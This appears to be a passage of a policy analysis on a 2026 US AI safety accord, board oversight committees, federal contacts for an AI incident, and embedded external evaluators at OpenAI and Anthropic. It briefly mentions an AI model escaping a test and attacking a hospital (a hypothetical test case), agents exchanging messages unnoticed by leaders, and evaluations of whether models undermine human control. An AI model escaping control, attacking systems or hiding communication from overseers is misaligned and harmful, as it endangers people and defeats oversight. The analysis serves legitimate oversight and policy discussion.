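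The outside auditor may not be fully independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what that auditor may see. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually make the audits more alike.

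### What the board committee must hear

The committee is to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors. This could fix a weakness of OpenAI's old board, which relied on the chief executive to tell it about safety reviews. Directors can compare the outside auditors' reports with what management has told them.

The commitment does not specify how often companies must report or what the reports must contain. The Accord's introduction uses the word "promptly" about identifying and resolving problems, not about telling directors about them. A company could meet the commitment by reporting to its committee every quarter. In the test case, the directors might read about the hospital attack two months later.

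The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated", but the commitment does not give it the power to stop a model or overrule the chief executive. Each company's board would have to grant those powers.

The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding".

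That summary is fair about enforcement, but the promise could still have legal consequences. A regulator might argue that a company misled the public by signing and then doing nothing, much as California's attorney general argues about OpenAI's assurances on testing. Shareholders suing over a failure of oversight could point out that the company had promised a committee and never created one. Neither argument is certain to succeed.

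A voluntary agreement also has some merit because companies can act on it immediately, while Australia does not expect its own law until 2027. Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", and the signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later.

### Which companies have a committee

OpenAI and Anthropic may not need a new committee. OpenAI could designate its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), though the SSC belongs to the Foundation's board and the Accord seems to mean the company's own board. The two boards have almost the same members, so the difference is unlikely to matter much in practice. Anthropic's safety and risk committee appears to qualify because it consists of two non-executive directors.

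The commitment requires more of Google, Meta and xAI, whose published safety frameworks don't mention a board committee on catastrophic risk. Even a committee of outsiders would not be fully independent at Meta, because Zuckerberg could replace its members.

The four commitments don't require a company to announce which committee it has designated, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has given the job to an existing committee or done nothing.

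OpenAI has publicly linked later work to the Accord. In November, it announced agreements with outside assessors and wrote that the agreements supported its commitment to independent assessments, according to ITPro.

### Whom a developer would call

In the test case, the company needs a federal official who can act on a warning at 02:00. The best agencies to contact are the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. A 2016 presidential directive put the FBI in charge of investigating serious cyberattacks and the department in charge of helping the victims. The directive was not about AI, but the hospital needs the same help whether a person or a model is attacking it.

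The company should probably call both the FBI and CISA. The FBI can investigate where else the model has been, while CISA can advise the hospital and warn others. A lawyer might hesitate to call the FBI because the company would be reporting its own system to an agency that investigates crimes, which is a reason to settle the question before an emergency.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, has more expertise in AI models but a different role. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes a voluntary agreement between OpenAI and CAISI to work together on the security of OpenAI's systems. CAISI's staff might be able to explain what an escaped model can do, which would make them a useful second contact.

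Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that gives the government another way to learn about dangerous models. The order provides for a 30-day review of the most advanced models and a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), an earlier draft set the review at 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected. A review before release could reveal that a model is good at hacking, but it would not help if a model escaped from a test months before its planned release.

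| Contact | Main role | Use in the test case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates cyberattacks | Early call about an attack in progress | Established role |
| CISA | Helps the owners of attacked systems | Advice for this hospital and warnings to others | Established role |
| CAISI | Tests and studies AI models | Technical advice | Established role, but not an emergency service |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Shares information about threats | Probably more useful afterwards | Ordered in June 2026 |
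| Super Intelligence Force | Led by Jay Clayton | Unclear | Announced in October 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | Contact between the two governments | None, unless the attack reaches China | Announced on 25 September 2026 |

The Super Intelligence Force could become the obvious place to call, since its name suggests that it handles this kind of problem. To plan around it, a developer needs to know more than its name and leader, including whether someone is on duty at night and whether that person can send help or would only pass the message to the FBI.

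The United States announced the channel with China after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and the next exchange between the two governments was due by November. Companies would not use the channel themselves, so if an American model attacked a hospital in Shanghai, its developer would first have to tell someone in Washington, who would then have to decide to contact Beijing. The channel could stop China from mistaking an accident for an attack by the US government, but only if the developer told Washington quickly. OpenAI spent four weeks on fact-finding before it told Australia, and a delay that long would make the channel almost useless.

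### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who work inside an AI company can also report bad news. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes assessments in which independent evaluators get "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, staff and documents. GovAI recommends that the assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns.

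Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the finished model also learns little about the harm a model can cause while only the company is using it, or about risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model and how staff respond to an alert.

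On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of what each of them will do:

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports |
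| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, selected tests and results, and safety documents | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal workings of models | Findings as the work progresses |

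Six people from Apollo are to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information from them for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not because it makes the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's reports. This gives Apollo some protection against censorship, but OpenAI can still remove confidential evidence that a reader would need to judge a finding.

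Outsiders are least likely to learn bad news from Goodfire's work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use them to improve safety. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, which may well make the models safer but isn't an audit.

### Whether they can go to the board or a government

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, without payment, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing for OpenAI.

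If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the SSC. It can also raise concerns with the SSC directly. At the end, the SSC receives the complete, unredacted findings, including anything about unreleased models that Transluce may not publish.

This gives the SSC evidence that does not come from management. But the terms for raising concerns cover disputes over the assessment, not what an evaluator should do on discovering that a model is attacking a hospital. The evaluator could presumably contact the committee then too, but a final report delivered after six weeks would come too late to help the patients.

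Transluce's published terms do not mention contacting a government. Telling the FBI is different from publishing a finding, but an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement would want to know in advance that it was allowed. California's SB 53 might not protect the evaluator, because its whistleblower provisions cover a developer's employees. OpenAI could add a sentence to each agreement permitting evaluators to warn the authorities and the victim when lives are in danger.

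### The argument over employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee who is not on the approved list, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

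Access to conversations matters because the earliest signs of danger may not be in any formal record. An internal team saw OpenAI's agents exchanging messages in May, but the leaders who handled the July emergency did not know about it. An outsider who could read staff discussions or talk informally with the right engineer might have found out, but one restricted to approved people and one training run probably would not have.

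Apollo's publication rules further reduce the value of such conversations. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI has some reason to want this rule, since informal remarks can be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

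OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors would have "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

This reply explains why OpenAI might start small, but not why Altman promised more. An employee has access to colleagues and internal messages, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. thezvi sensibly concludes that the agreements are worth having because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but that they do not meet the commitment. He also points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which may be the most important omission for an emergency.

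Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessment's terms support much of the criticism. For example, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR can still set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected.

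More access would not solve everything. When METR and Redwood researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or "missing key details". A team of six working inside OpenAI for four months will face a similar problem and will need to know where to look, which employees could tell them.

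Those employees may be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's review of the breach. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the review. He called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The three have an obvious grievance, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss them. But their former colleagues could reasonably conclude that speaking frankly to an evaluator is risky.

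By December, Apollo was complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The companies may be describing different things, because OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into two stages and might have been discussing only the first. But the published plan covered safety tests and internal use as well as training. If Meinke is right, Apollo can no longer answer most of its original questions.

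### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and Altman then adopted its standard of employee-level access. It is fairer to compare the two companies' contracts than their promises, because OpenAI's promise sounded just as generous as Anthropic's until OpenAI published its terms. For Anthropic too, the important terms are who approves the evaluators, whether they can read internal messages and whom they can call when something goes wrong.

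The Long-Term Benefit Trust's right to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports is a useful precedent. If Anthropic also let the trustees approve embedded evaluators, its management would have less influence over who was chosen.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for its own research, and has delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027. The 14-day wait could give evaluators time to examine a new model and raise concerns with the directors before Anthropic's staff start relying on it.
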